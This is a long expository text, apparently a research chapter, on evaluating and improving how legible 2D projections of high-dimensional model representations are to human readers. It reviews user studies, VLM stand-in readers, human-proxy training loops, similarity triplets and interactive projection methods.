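The same 20 people saw 25 formulas for ten seconds each, then tried to write each one from memory and rated how easy it was to understand. All 20 reproduced log(x), but only one reproduced 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x, which the participants rated "difficult". Across the formulas, the difficulty ratings and the number of failures had a correlation of 0.94. Longer and more deeply nested formulas scored worse, while those that broke up into a few compact parts scored better.

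Recall is an imperfect test of understanding, since someone can understand a weighted sum of five columns and still forget the weights. But a principal component of the researcher's table is a weighted sum of 768 columns. A plot of it could look clear and still have an axis that nobody can interpret from its formula.

### Liked views and correctly read views

Icke and Rosenberg's participants rated plots, which does not show whether people can use the plots to answer questions correctly. *DumbleDR* reports a larger study of preference, with 54 participants, most of them familiar with machine learning and visualisation. It used 11 collections of images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of buildings. The plots showed thumbnails instead of dots, so participants could see which image was at each position.

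In each round, a participant saw eight projections of one collection and divided 15 points among them, giving none more than four. They could also mark a projection as bad. On average, 18.5% of ratings went against the majority, ranging from 11% for photographs of household objects to 24% for photographs of buildings in Oxford. The participants mostly preferred UMAP to t-SNE, t-SNE to PCA and PCA to random projections, although they disliked UMAP when it used only two neighbours.

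The researchers then trained models to predict these preferences from automated measures, always testing them on a collection not in the training data. Given two projections, the best model picked the preferred one 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. It reached 78% on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. A simpler linear model reached 62%. The most useful measures included how sparse or stringy the cloud of dots looked and how often a dot lay closest to the centre of its own class.

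All of these describe only the picture. A program could raise the predicted preference without making the plot more faithful, for instance by pulling the classes into tight clumps. The 70% is therefore a useful result about taste, but it doesn't show which plot will lead a researcher to correct answers.

*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques* reports a study in which sixty participants, nearly all graduate students, viewed plots of eight datasets made with twelve projection methods. The dots were grey, and participants answered each question by drawing a loop around dots. The researchers scored each loop by precision, the share of selected dots that belonged to the right cluster, and recall, the share of that cluster's dots inside the loop. They took the right answers from the class labels and from distances and densities in the original data. Afterwards, participants ranked the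 twelve plots of each dataset by how well they thought the plots separated clusters.

UMAP and t-SNE did best at finding clusters, with precisions of 89% and 85% and nearly identical recalls, and they were also the two favourites. Across the twelve methods, the preference ranking correlated with both precision (0.73) and recall (0.76) on this task, so people who like a plot for its clusters are often right about the clusters.

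The agreement broke down when participants had to find the nearest cluster to a highlighted one:

| Method | Preference score (1 to 12) | Precision, nearest cluster | Recall, nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 9.26 (highest) | 43.9% | 54.4% |
| PCA | 5.86 | 39.3% | 73.5% |
| NMF | 4.53 (lowest) | 43.7% | 75.4% |

NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) describes each row as a sum of parts with no negative amounts. The participants liked it least, yet it had almost the same precision as UMAP and much better recall. Merged clusters probably don't explain the high recall. When a plot merges several clusters, people select all of them at once, which raises recall but normally lowers precision, and NMF had the second-highest precision of the twelve.

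No method was good at this task, and the average precision was 32%. The datasets have between three and eight clusters, so someone who saw every cluster perfectly and picked one of the others at random would be right about 28% of the time. The average for finding the densest cluster was 29%, against 21% for a random pick. Both baselines are calculated from the numbers of clusters. Readers could learn very little about these two questions from most of the plots.

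The study's scores for t-SNE and UMAP are probably somewhat inflated. Before the main test, 20 other people chose the best of five settings for each method that had a suitable setting to adjust, and they knew the number and sizes of the classes. PCA and NMF had no such setting. The researchers also picked datasets whose classes were visible in at least one projection. Someone with unlabelled sentences has none of this help and should expect to score below 89%.

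### Projections built for perceived separation

If a formula predicts what people see, a program can search for the projection that scores best on it. According to *DumbleDR*, Wang and colleagues did this with measures of class separation that earlier studies had compared with people's judgments. Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2023) report in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Topic Models and Dimensionality Reduction Methods* that Wang and colleagues evaluated the resulting projections with measurements and human judgments.

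The principle is the same as in projection pursuit, with perceived separation as the index. In the simplest version, the program starts with a matrix W, draws the coloured dots, computes the score, changes W slightly and keeps the change if the score improves.

One suitable index is distance consistency, the share of dots that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to that of any other class. In the example with two columns, it is nearly 100%. When the columns become a single diagonal line, it falls to about 50%, because the two centres nearly coincide and a dot's position along the line is unrelated to its class. A linear probe scores 100% on both plots. Training on the probe's loss might therefore produce the unreadable version, which training on distance consistency would avoid.

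How well a separation index matches human judgment depends on what it measures. Distance consistency gives a low score to a ring of one class around a blob of another because both have the same centre, although a person sees them as clearly separate. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques* reports that Michaël Aupetit and Michael Sedlmair compared a large set of separation measures. The best predictor of human judgments was the average share of a dot's neighbours that belong to its own class, which correctly rates the ring and blob as separate.

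Any such method also uses the labels, so the researcher should fit W on some sentences and show readers the others, as with LDA. She should also run the distortion measures from the previous section.

The researcher also needs to test whether people can read the final view. A measure of readability may agree with people on ordinary plots and still fail on the unusual ones that score highest, because the program searches through many candidates and will find any weakness in the measure.

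### Small models trained on people's answers

Researchers can also train a model on people's answers instead of writing a formula. In *HPSCAN*, Hartwig, v. Onzenoodt and colleagues (2023) asked 384 people to mark the clusters in 1,464 scatterplots of real data, collecting five markings for each plot. They then trained a neural network that takes the coordinates of 512 dots and predicts which cluster a person would put each dot in and how much people would agree about it.

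The second prediction matters because people often mark the same plot differently. When five people give three different answers, a single "human" answer would be misleading.

A model of this kind is a human proxy, and its value depends on whose answers it was trained on. Hartwig and colleagues list ten collections of human judgments about scatterplots. The largest, with 152,000 responses, came from only five people, and another came from two. A proxy trained on so few people may learn their habits rather than anything general about perception. It is also limited to the task it was trained for. A person trained to outline clusters might also notice a ring, but a model that has learned only to assign dots to clusters has no output for one.

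### Vision-language models as stand-in readers

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so a researcher can show it a plot and ask the same question she would ask a person. It needs no special training and can answer thousands of questions overnight. So far, evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that its answers do not match people's well.

*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) makes the most direct comparison between models and people. It gave eight models six tests of how well people understand charts. The models generally scored lower than people, and the items that people found hard were not necessarily the ones on which the models did badly. The second result matters more for using a model in place of human readers. The tests cover charts in general rather than projections of high-dimensional data, and newer models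 may well score higher. But a higher score would not by itself show that models make errors on the same plots as people.

Ranatunga, Goulart and Papalexakis (2026), in *Can a Vision-Language Model Tune Clustering In Context?*, used plots much more like the researcher's. They showed Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, 1,000 pairs of scatterplots with coloured clusters and asked which clustering was better. The model was almost always right when the data had a few clear groups, even overlapping ones, but did considerably worse with many small groups or with noise. Its 1-to-10 scores for single plots correlated strongly with the silhouette score for the clear groups, hardly at all for many small groups or uniform noise, and negatively for normal noise.

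Ranatunga and colleagues evaluated the model only against the silhouette score. They describe its difficulty with ambiguous plots as similar to a person's, but they tested no people. Pure noise has no correct clustering, so a disagreement with the silhouette score there may not be a mistake.

*Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores t-SNE and UMAP plots and adjusts their settings. In one example, it gave an initial t-SNE plot of human kidney cells 6.8 out of 10. Whether people can read higher-scoring plots better remains to be tested.

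*Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025) cites findings that language models can struggle to reproduce how people respond to changes in a chart's layout, and that they may respond to the topic of the data instead. This matters for projections because they contain only layout. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which is not about plots, found that models could reproduce whether an effect existed and its direction, but not reliably its size. If this carries over to plots, a model might help a researcher discard the worst of 50 candidate views, but it could not predict that readers will get 80% right.

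A model that stands in for human readers can also perform too well. *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) lists as a limitation that language models can outperform human participants. A model that detects differences people can't see would accept views that a machine can use but people can't read.

A researcher who uses a model as a stand-in for human readers should give the model and a group of people the same plots and compare their answers item by item, because equally accurate readers can still disagree on many items. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this expected agreement. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), so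 here 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0 and 90% gives 0.69. The model's kappa with a person should be judged against the kappa between two people, which may be low for an ambiguous plot.

She should also check that the model is using the picture. *Does visualization help AI understand data?* (2025) has a good design for this, with five conditions: the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, the numbers with the wrong plot, the numbers with the correct plot, and the correct plot alone. The last condition is the important one for testing legibility, because a model that also has the coordinates can work out the answer from them, as a probe does. She can add the wrong plot alone as a control. If the model does as well with the wrong plot as with the correct one, its answers come from the wording of the question or from prior knowledge of the data.

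## Learning a projection from people's answers

A neural network that predicts people's answers can be used to improve a projection as well as to rate finished views. A program can calculate how the predictions would change if the dots moved slightly, and adjust the projection until the predicted answers are correct. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, built a training procedure on this idea and tested it with people reading scatterplots. Each reader's answers changed the projection that the same reader saw in the next round.

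### From an input to an answer

Hilgard and colleagues divide the path from an input to an answer into three steps. In the first, which they call the embedding, a projection φ with adjustable weights θ turns the input x into a few numbers, z = φ_θ(x). Then a fixed display rule ρ turns z into something a person can look at, such as a scatterplot. Finally, the person gives an answer, a = h(ρ(z)), where h stands for whatever happens between seeing the display and answering. To shorten the formulas, they include the display rule in h and write a = h(z).

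The aim is to find weights θ that make people's answers match the correct labels y over all the training inputs:

minimise Σ_i ℓ(y_i, h(φ_θ(x_i))),

where ℓ is a loss that is larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

A program normally solves such a problem by working out how the loss changes with each weight. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of three factors:

∂ℓ/∂θ = ∂ℓ/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂θ.

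A computer can calculate the first and last factors. The middle one is how much a person's answer changes when the dots move slightly, and nobody has a formula for that. A person will almost always give the same answer after such a small movement, so the slope can't be estimated from a single answer.

The researcher would need far too many answers to measure the slope by experiment. Suppose readers are right about 70% of the time, and a small change to one weight would raise this by 2 percentage points. To detect the difference at two standard errors, she would need about 4,200 answers for the old view and 4,200 for the new one. She would have to do the same for every other weight, and measure them all again after each update.

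Hilgard and colleagues substitute a human proxy for the person in this calculation. The proxy is a small neural network ĥ that predicts the person's answer from z. Unlike the person, it has a formula, so its derivative ∂ĥ/∂z can replace the missing factor.

### The loop

The procedure alternates between asking people and training:

1. Start with some weights θ.
2. Draw a sample of inputs with the current projection and collect people's answers.
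3. Train the proxy to predict those answers from z.
4. Hold the proxy fixed and change θ so that its predicted answers match the correct labels, using the labelled training inputs.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new projection.

The proxy learns from people's answers, so if a reader mistakes a ring for an X, the proxy has to learn to reproduce that mistake. The program then uses the label to identify the answer as wrong and moves the projection away from views in which the reader would probably make the same mistake.

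For one ring, the proxy might give the correct answer a probability of 60%. With the usual logarithmic loss, this ring adds −ln 0.6 = 0.51 to the total. If turning the view slightly raised the probability to 65%, it would add only 0.43. The program sums these effects over all the training inputs and turns the view in the direction that lowers the total. A few answers can therefore affect how it draws a thousand inputs, but the procedure only works for distinctions the researcher already has labels for.

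The proxy doesn't need to be very accurate. If a change of view would raise accuracy from 70% to 72% but the proxy predicts a rise from 55% to 65%, the update still goes in the right direction. The model in *DumbleDR* has a harder task, because it has to rank projections of datasets it has never seen. Hilgard and colleagues' proxy only has to work for views close to the current one, and they retrain it in every round.

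### Crosses and rings in three dimensions

In the scatterplot experiment, each item was a cloud of 40 points in three-dimensional space. The points formed either an X or an O in one plane, with random noise of a similar size in the direction perpendicular to it. Hilgard and colleagues generated 1,000 such clouds, showed people a flat plot of each, and asked whether the cloud was an X or an O.

The projection was linear, implemented as a 3 × 3 matrix φ, and readers saw the first two of its three outputs. A penalty on φᵀφ − I, where I is the identity matrix, pushed φ towards a pure rotation, which discouraged squashed views like the single diagonal line in the previous section.

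The proxy divides each plot into a 6 × 6 grid and counts the dots in each box. It uses soft counts, in which a dot near the edge of one box also counts partly towards the next. With ordinary counts, a tiny movement of a dot would usually change none of them, so the gradient would be zero. Three small filters, each covering 3 × 3 boxes, then slide across the grid, and a final layer turns their strongest responses into a probability for the reader's answer. The network has only a few dozen weights, but it can represent the difference between a clear X and a clear O because, on a grid this coarse, the X fills the middle boxes and the O leaves them empty.

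Twelve computer science students watched an instructional video, then went through a training phase and a test phase, each with up to five rounds of 15 plots. The program updated the projection between rounds. The students never learned which of their answers were right and never saw a machine's prediction.

In the test phase, average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, and 75% of the students reached 100%. In the typical run shown in the paper, people could not make sense of the first view, although a machine classifier was fully accurate on it. By the fourth round, the crosses and rings were easy to see. Hilgard and colleagues report that the first views were also hard to read when they started from a fully accurate machine-only model instead of random weights. This is direct evidence that a machine can use a projection that people can't read, and that people's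 answers can help make it readable.

### How strong the evidence is

Nine of the twelve students reached 100%. If the 91% average counts them at 100%, the other three averaged about 64%, no better than the group did at the start. The procedure seems to have worked completely for most students and hardly at all for a few.

The 100% scores are also less certain than they look, because each comes from only 15 plots. Someone whose true accuracy is 82% has about a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) of getting all 15 right. The program also stopped as soon as a student had a perfect round in the test phase, so a lucky round became the final score. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one perfect round is 23% for someone with a constant accuracy of 82%, and 68% for someone with a constant accuracy of 90%.

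Luck can't explain the whole improvement, though. At a constant accuracy of 68%, a student would have only about a 1.5% chance of at least one perfect round in five, so probably none of the twelve students would have had one. The views almost certainly got easier to read, but it is less clear that nine people could read them without error.

Practice is another possible explanation. Hilgard and colleagues found an improvement of only 3 percentage points between the first round of the training phase and the first round of the test phase, which suggests that the students had not simply got better at the task. But each of these rounds had at most 180 answers in total, so the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. They also don't report a control group with a fixed projection, which would have been a stronger check.

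The main limitation of this result is that the clouds have only three dimensions. Any two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space share at least a line, so every undistorted view of these clouds includes at least one direction of the plane that contains the shape. The worst case looks like the invented view in the previous section, with one shape axis and one noise axis. A completely random starting plane has about a 13% chance of lying within 30° of the right one and a 50% chance of lying within 60°. The students' 68% in the first round fits this, since some starting views were probably half readable already.

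To find the right plane, the program has to get two angles right in three dimensions, but it would have to get 1,532 numbers right in 768 dimensions. A random view preserves, on average, two thirds of a vector's squared length in three dimensions, but only 2/768, or about 0.3%, in 768. The first plots would therefore look like noise, and the proxy could learn almost nothing from readers' answers.

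The method may work on larger tables because the proxy uses only the flat plot, so the number of answers it needs depends mainly on the display, not the number of columns. Once the proxy can recognise what a reader would call an X, the program can find the plane mostly from the labels. But with 1,532 free numbers and a modest number of labelled examples, the program could separate the classes by chance, so the researcher would again have to test readers on held-out items.

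A better test would separate training from measurement. After the last update, the researcher could show each reader 60 new clouds in the final view, mixed with 60 in a fixed random view. If a reader got all 60 right in the final view, the researcher could rule out a true accuracy below about 95% at the 5% level, compared with 82% for 15 plots.

### A private code between reader and program

Many of the final views showed a recognisable X and O, but some worked only for the person who had trained them. Hilgard and colleagues give the example of a user who associates straight lines with the letter X. That person's answers may lead the program to any projection in which the X clouds have many points along a line, even one that doesn't show a cross.

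This could happen without the reader learning anything. Suppose the reader already tends to call streaky plots "X". The proxy learns this habit, and the program turns the projection until the X clouds look streaky and the O clouds don't. The reader then scores 100% because the projection fits the habit. The view is legible to this reader for the question "X or O?", but someone else may see two kinds of smear without knowing which is X.

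This may be fine for a plot that one analyst will use every day, but it isn't for a plot in a published paper. The researcher can check for private codes by showing each final view to people who took no part in training it and asking them to draw the shape they see instead of choosing between two letters. She could also train on answers from many people, which would favour habits they share.

### Faces that advise on loans

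A linear projection applies the same weighted sums to every input, which limits how far it can rearrange the dots to raise readers' scores. A flexible neural network is much less constrained, and could learn to identify questions and put all their dots on the left. Readers would then score very well, but they would learn only the network's prediction from the plot.

Hilgard and colleagues looked for this problem in a second experiment, which used faces instead of scatterplots. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, decided whether to approve loans from a real dataset. They saw the main facts about each loan next to a face whose expression came from a neural network. The instructions explained that the face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant. The experiment used about 5,000 decisions.

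At first the faces were arbitrary, and the workers did worse with them than with no advice. After six rounds, they were right 69% of the time with the faces, compared with 57.5% without advice and 70% when they saw a model's predicted probability of repayment. The model alone was right 73% of the time.

Hilgard and colleagues tested whether the faces conveyed more than "approve" or "deny" by swapping them among loans for which the proxy predicted the same decision. If the faces had conveyed only the decision, the swap would not have changed accuracy. Accuracy fell, so they must have conveyed something more.

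That extra information could still be fairly simple. Even if the face expressed only a score between 0 and 100, swapping faces would lower accuracy, because a swap might replace a 95 with a 55. Hilgard and colleagues point out that no single feature of the face closely tracked the predicted answers (R² was at most 0.7), but the network could have spread one score over several features. A stricter test would swap faces only between loans with nearly the same predicted probability.

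The loans' own data provide better evidence. A linear model could recover a loan's interest rate quite well from the numbers that set the face's expression (R² = 0.79), and its term less well (R² = 0.57), but it could not recover the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The rate and term were recoverable partly because the training also rewarded faces from which a second network could reconstruct the input.

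The researcher can't apply the swapping test directly to the crosses and rings. If she swapped the plots of two X clouds, readers would still correctly answer "X", even though the plot is an accurate picture of the data. To find out whether a view shows more than the label, she has to ask readers about something the training did not reward, such as which of two questions is closer in meaning to a third.

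A third experiment used simulated doctors. The risk to a patient depended on diabetes, heart disease and the delay before reaching the emergency room, and only the doctor knew the delay. A linear model had data on the two medical conditions and on race and income, which were correlated with the delay. Trained by itself, the model used all four variables and was 89% accurate. Some of the simulated doctors were less likely to add what they knew about the delay when the model gave weight to race or income. For these doctors, the procedure learned to rely on the two conditions and let the doctor account for the delay, and accuracy reached 100%. The procedure had no advantage for doctors who never used the delay. The best display therefore depends on what readers know and how they use the display, although real doctors may not behave like any of the simulated ones.

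### Where the loop can fail

The loop works only if people's answers vary with what they see. If every plot looks like noise, people guess, and the proxy can't learn anything from their answers. Hilgard and colleagues say this is unlikely with their three-dimensional clouds but can't be ruled out in four or more dimensions. This is because two planes in four dimensions can meet at a single point, so a view can miss the shape entirely.

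They suggest two ways to choose a better start. One is to train the projection with an ordinary classifier first, so that it at least keeps the relevant columns. For the researcher's table of sentences, this would mean starting from a view that a machine can use, then using people's answers to make it legible. The other is to choose a reasonable range of displays by hand and train the projection to produce that range before using any labels. They did this for the faces, to avoid expressions that people would find strange, using a Wasserstein GAN, a pair of networks in which one generates examples and the other is trained to tell them apart from the desired ones.

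Each update to the projection produces plots unlike those people have answered questions about, so the proxy's predictions become less reliable the more the projection changes. In the early rounds, it helped to train the proxy on the previous round's answers as well as the new ones, and to regularize its weights to avoid overfitting a small set of answers.

Hilgard and colleagues also tried stopping each update when the proxy's uncertainty had grown too much. In the loan experiment, they stopped when the uncertainty had doubled or after 2,000 passes through the data, whichever came first. The uncertainty rule took effect only in the first round. They regard choosing a consistent scheme as an open problem.

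Another difficulty is that readers can be inconsistent with themselves and with each other. Hilgard and colleagues found that bonuses did not meaningfully change the Mechanical Turk workers' performance, and they cite research in which about a quarter of such workers did several tasks at once or took breaks. They accepted only workers in the United States with a long record of approved tasks, and added a reading comprehension check and a test to keep out bots. They also recruited new workers for each round, so that practice could not explain the rise in accuracy. They trained the proxy on several people's answers to each loan.

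Even with careful readers, the loop can settle on a mediocre view. Because it improves the view in small steps, it may stop where every small change makes the view worse, even if a much better one exists elsewhere. The result depends on the starting weights and on who answered in each round. The paper doesn't offer a solution. Running the loop from several starting points and comparing the final views on new readers would help, but it would require several times as many answers.

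### Response time as a measure of legibility

A search can also use people's responses without a proxy or gradients. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) did this to choose between models that predict about equally well. Hilgard and colleagues call it the only earlier work they knew of that fed human responses back into a learning system.

The "prior" in the title comes from Bayesian statistics. Lage and colleagues look for the model M that maximises p(X|M) · p(M), where p(X|M) measures how well M fits the data X, and p(M) is a preference between models that doesn't depend on the data. Usually p(M) comes from a formula, such as one that favours models with few parts, but Lage and colleagues use people instead. A person gets the model and the values for one case, and works out what the model would predict. The model's score is a fixed maximum minus the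 average time this takes.

Since every score requires a user study, they first train 500 decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no rules) and keep those above an accuracy threshold, a step that needs no participants. A Gaussian process, which estimates an untested item's value from similar items, then predicts the response time for each remaining tree and how uncertain that prediction is. The program next tests the tree with the lowest μ − σ, where μ is the predicted time and σ the uncertainty. A tree with a prediction of 14 ± 4 seconds therefore goes before one with 12 ± 1, because it could turn out to be faster.

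Lage and colleagues ran ten steps of this search on each of two datasets, with machine learning researchers as the participants. Average response times fell as the search went on. Practice probably explains little of this drop, because one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about 2 seconds faster, which was small compared with the differences between trees. The search led to trees with few branching points and short paths on data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, and to trees that used few columns on census data. No single formula for simplicity would have produced both results.

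They first tried the study on Mechanical Turk but stopped using it because people's times varied too much. A small group whose members each completed the whole series gave more consistent results. Hilgard and colleagues were able to train with Mechanical Turk workers, but they recorded decisions instead of times, and someone who takes a break can still give a useful decision.

The same design would suit the researcher's problem. Classifier accuracy alone can't identify a readable view, so she could generate 500 projections on which a classifier is at least 95% accurate, then search for the ones that people read fastest. But the search can only succeed if at least one of the 500 is legible, and in 768 dimensions random candidates may all look like noise. Reading time is also a poor score by itself, because people may guess quickly when they can't read a plot. She should set a minimum accuracy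 for readers and compare times only among the views that meet it.

### Similarity triplets

People can also answer questions about the inputs themselves, without seeing a plot. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed people a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. Each answer gives a triplet of the reference r, the chosen image p and the other image q.

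They used these triplets together with class labels to train an image model. If d is the distance between two representations, a triplet adds

max(d(r, p) − d(r, q) + 1, 0)

to the loss. With d(r, p) = 2.0 and d(r, q) = 2.5, it adds 0.5. It adds nothing once q is at least 1 unit further from the reference than p. The total loss gives equal weight to this term and to the ordinary classification loss, so the model has to separate the classes and also place images near those that people find similar.

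To test whether this helped, Liu and colleagues asked people to classify a new image. They showed people the image and its nearest neighbour from each class in the model's representation, but not the model's prediction. In the random condition, they replaced the neighbours with random members of each class.

| Examples chosen by | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
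| Model trained on labels and triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Random choice | 77.5% | 65.9% |

The label-only models classified images with over 97% accuracy, but their nearest neighbours helped people no more than random X-rays did, and with butterflies and moths they helped less than random pictures. A very accurate model's representation can evidently place images close together that people see as unrelated, so a projection that preserves those neighbours perfectly may still be hard to understand.

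The triplets seem to help because they record similarity judgments, not because they give the model extra information about the labels. Liu and colleagues checked this with a simulated person who judged pictures of invented insects. Triplets derived from the labels alone lowered that person's accuracy from 90% to 72%. Triplets that compared only pictures from the same class, and so contained no label information, raised it to 96%.

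The results with real people have some weaknesses. The butterfly and moth data contain only 200 images, 40 of them for testing. When people compared the two models' neighbours directly, they preferred those from the triplet-trained model only 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays. The X-ray result could easily be chance. These comparisons covered only neighbours from the predicted class, so the large gains in accuracy may come mostly from better examples of the other class.

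Training on triplets also changes the representation. This is fine for building a helpful classifier, but a researcher who wants to know how an existing model represents its inputs would be looking at a new model that people had helped to shape. To avoid this, she can keep the 768 numbers fixed and use the triplets only to choose W, with d as the distance between dots on the page. The plot would then favour the parts of the original representation that agree with people's sense of similarity. It could also hide the parts that don't, and those may be the ones she wants to find.

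### Tests since 2021

No one appears to have published a replication of the X-and-O experiment or a larger version with more readers or more dimensions. The closest later test comes from research on artificial vision. Retinal implants produce blurry flashes of light that differ from person to person, and engineers want to tune each implant using the wearer's own choices. Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried this with 17 sighted students, who looked at simulated implant images on a screen, in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*.

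In each trial, a student read a description of a target, such as "number eight", and picked the better of two images. After each choice, a Gaussian process updated its estimates of 13 settings that describe the simulated wearer. The next trial compared the current best settings with those whose estimates were most uncertain. After 60 choices, the students compared the tuned images with those from two untuned methods in 39 more trials.

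Sixteen of the 17 students preferred the tuned images. All 17 did when Schoinas and colleagues deliberately gave the system wrong values for the brightness threshold, and 14 did when the simulated wearer was unlike any in the training data. This is a better test than the one with crosses and rings in one respect, because every student judged the tuned result against fixed alternatives after tuning ended. But it measured which image the students preferred, not whether they could identify the digit without already knowing it.

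Earlier work on these implants had used a simulated user who tended to choose the image with the smaller pixel-by-pixel error. The students agreed with this simulated user in only about 50% of trials, the rate expected by chance. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of trials, since the program selects pairs whose outcome is uncertain. The final error was also much higher with real people than in the simulations (0.27 compared with 0.07), although the students still preferred the result. A researcher who developed a projection entirely with a simulated reader could likewise optimise for something that real readers don't use.

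## Adjusting a projection by moving points or describing concepts

Users can say directly how a projection should look, by dragging points to where they belong or by naming the concept that should organise the plot. People who train a projection through a human proxy only answer questions about a view. Researchers call the dragging method semantic interaction, because the program interprets each movement as a statement about meaning and changes the projection accordingly. Most of these methods are meant to help analysts sort documents or photographs, and a view that sorts them well can still be a poor guide to what a model represents.

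### One drag, step by step

Han, Faust and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable interactive projections of images*, describe a complete cycle. Their program runs each photograph through ResNet18, a small image classifier, and keeps 512 numbers from near the end of the network. It gives every column k a weight w_k and measures the distance between rows x_i and x_j as

d(w, x_i, x_j) = √(Σ_k w_k² (x_ik − x_jk)²).

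The program then places the dots so that distances on the page match these weighted distances as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ_{i<j} (‖y_i − y_j‖ − d(w, x_i, x_j))².

At first all the weights are equal. When the user drags some dots to new positions y*, the program keeps those positions fixed and looks for the weights that fit them. Over the dragged dots, it minimises

Σ_{i<j} (‖y*_i − y*_j‖ − d(w, x_i, x_j))² / Σ_{i<j} d(w, x_i, x_j)².

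It scales the new weights so that they add up to 1, and redraws the whole plot with them.

Suppose a table has two columns, one for sentence length and one that separates questions from statements. Sentence A is a short question at (0, 0), B a long question at (4, 0) and C a short statement at (0, 3). With both columns weighted 0.5, A is 2 from B and 1.5 from C, so the plot puts the two short sentences closest together. The researcher thinks the two questions belong together and drags B towards A until they are 0.5 apart. B is now √(0.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.58 from C.

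Weights of 0.125 and 0.5 reproduce all three distances exactly, and scaling turns them into 0.2 and 0.8. In the new plot, A is 0.8 from B and 2.4 from C. This single drag reorganises the plot by sentence type and also affects sentences that the researcher never touched. For example, a long statement D at (4, 3) was 1.5 from B, the other long sentence, and 2 from C. It is now 2.4 from B and 0.8 from C.

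The drag indicated only that A and B are alike. The program would have computed the same weights if the second column had instead recorded whether a sentence mentions animals, and both A and B mentioned them. Dragging several varied examples makes such a coincidence less likely.

Han and colleagues tried the method on 60 photographs of edamame pods, 20 at each of three stages: ready to harvest, late to harvest and diseased. After an analyst dragged some pods into three groups, the program took about 25 seconds to produce a plot with three main clusters that matched the stages. When the analyst grouped the same pods by number of seeds, the new plot showed a gradual progression instead of separate groups, and two three-seed pods appeared near the two-seed pods.

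The program also highlights the parts of each photograph that matter most under the current weights. For the two misplaced pods, the highlights showed that a disease spot dominated the picture or that the outline of three seeds was hard to see. In another trial, the user separated photographs of animals with open mouths from those with closed mouths. Two open-mouthed sharks that the user had not dragged moved to the correct group, which is better evidence than the positions of the dragged animals.

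To find out how many drags the method needs, Han and colleagues replaced the user with a program that knew the correct classes. On 300 photographs of five kinds of animal, most of the improvement came from the first five to ten examples per class. But the program set the distance between every two classes to √2, and five groups can't all be equally far apart on a flat screen. A real user therefore can't give such a clear instruction and may need more drags.

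### Changing the axes, the distances or the model

When the user moves points, targeted projection pursuit instead searches for the linear projection W whose view comes closest to the user's arrangement. This arrangement replaces the index used in ordinary projection pursuit.

The program can match almost any arrangement of the 20 dragged sentences exactly, even a random one, because a linear projection can do this whenever there are fewer dragged sentences than columns in the table. Users can therefore tell whether the arrangement reflects anything in the table only by looking at the other 1,980 sentences.

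Dis-Function, a 2012 system, learns a distance function. *Interactive dimensionality reduction using similarity projections* (Spathis, Passalis and Tefas, 2018) describes it as moving the selected points in the direction the user wants while trying to keep the relative distances among the unselected points. This makes it less likely to rearrange the whole plot in response to one drag.

Spathis and colleagues themselves change the projection function f, which can be linear or nonlinear. They first turn distances on the page into similarities between 0 and 1,

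P_ij = exp(−‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖² / σ),

and then adjust f to minimise the average of M_ij (P_ij − T_ij)², where T_ij is the similarity that the user's arrangement implies and M_ij is the importance of that pair. Two dots that are already far apart have a similarity close to 0, and moving them further apart barely changes it. An outlier therefore has less influence than it would in a method that matches distances directly.

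In a test with simulated drags, a program moved 35 of 1,240 handwritten digits from four classes towards their class centres and then projected the rest. With PCA as the starting view, assigning each dot to the nearest class centre gave a precision of 78% for the nonlinear version, 36% for the linear one and 73% for LAMP, the best older method. With t-SNE as the starting view, LAMP reached 74% and the nonlinear version 69%. The nonlinear version also placed neighbours more faithfully than the other methods on wine and breast cancer data, but had no clear advantage on the digits or on patches of outdoor photographs.

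A second version of the method is meant to keep more of the original structure. When the user moves a dot, the program pulls it towards its new neighbours on the page and also pulls its neighbours from the original table along with it, giving the original neighbours twice the weight. In a set of face photographs, dragging the faces that looked far left and far right to opposite sides also arranged the faces vertically by whether they looked up or down. The user had not asked for the vertical order, so it must have come from the data. Comparing the result with the starting view would show whether the drag revealed this order or it was already visible.

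DeepSI, which Yali Bian and Chris North published in 2021, fine-tunes the network that computes the text representations so that the new vectors fit the user's arrangement. This can capture distinctions that no reweighting of the original columns could. But as with the model trained on similarity triplets, a researcher who wants to study the original representation ends up looking at a different one.

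### Concepts as anchors

A user can place whole concepts on the plot instead of moving individual items. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) places these concepts, called anchors, on a ring around the data. The user defines an anchor with a few example documents or a list of keywords, and each document moves towards the anchors it resembles.

An anchor at angle θ_k on a ring of radius r has the position V_k = (r cos θ_k, r sin θ_k). If s_k is a document's similarity to anchor k, the document's position is

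Σ_k (s_k / Σ_j s_j) V_k.

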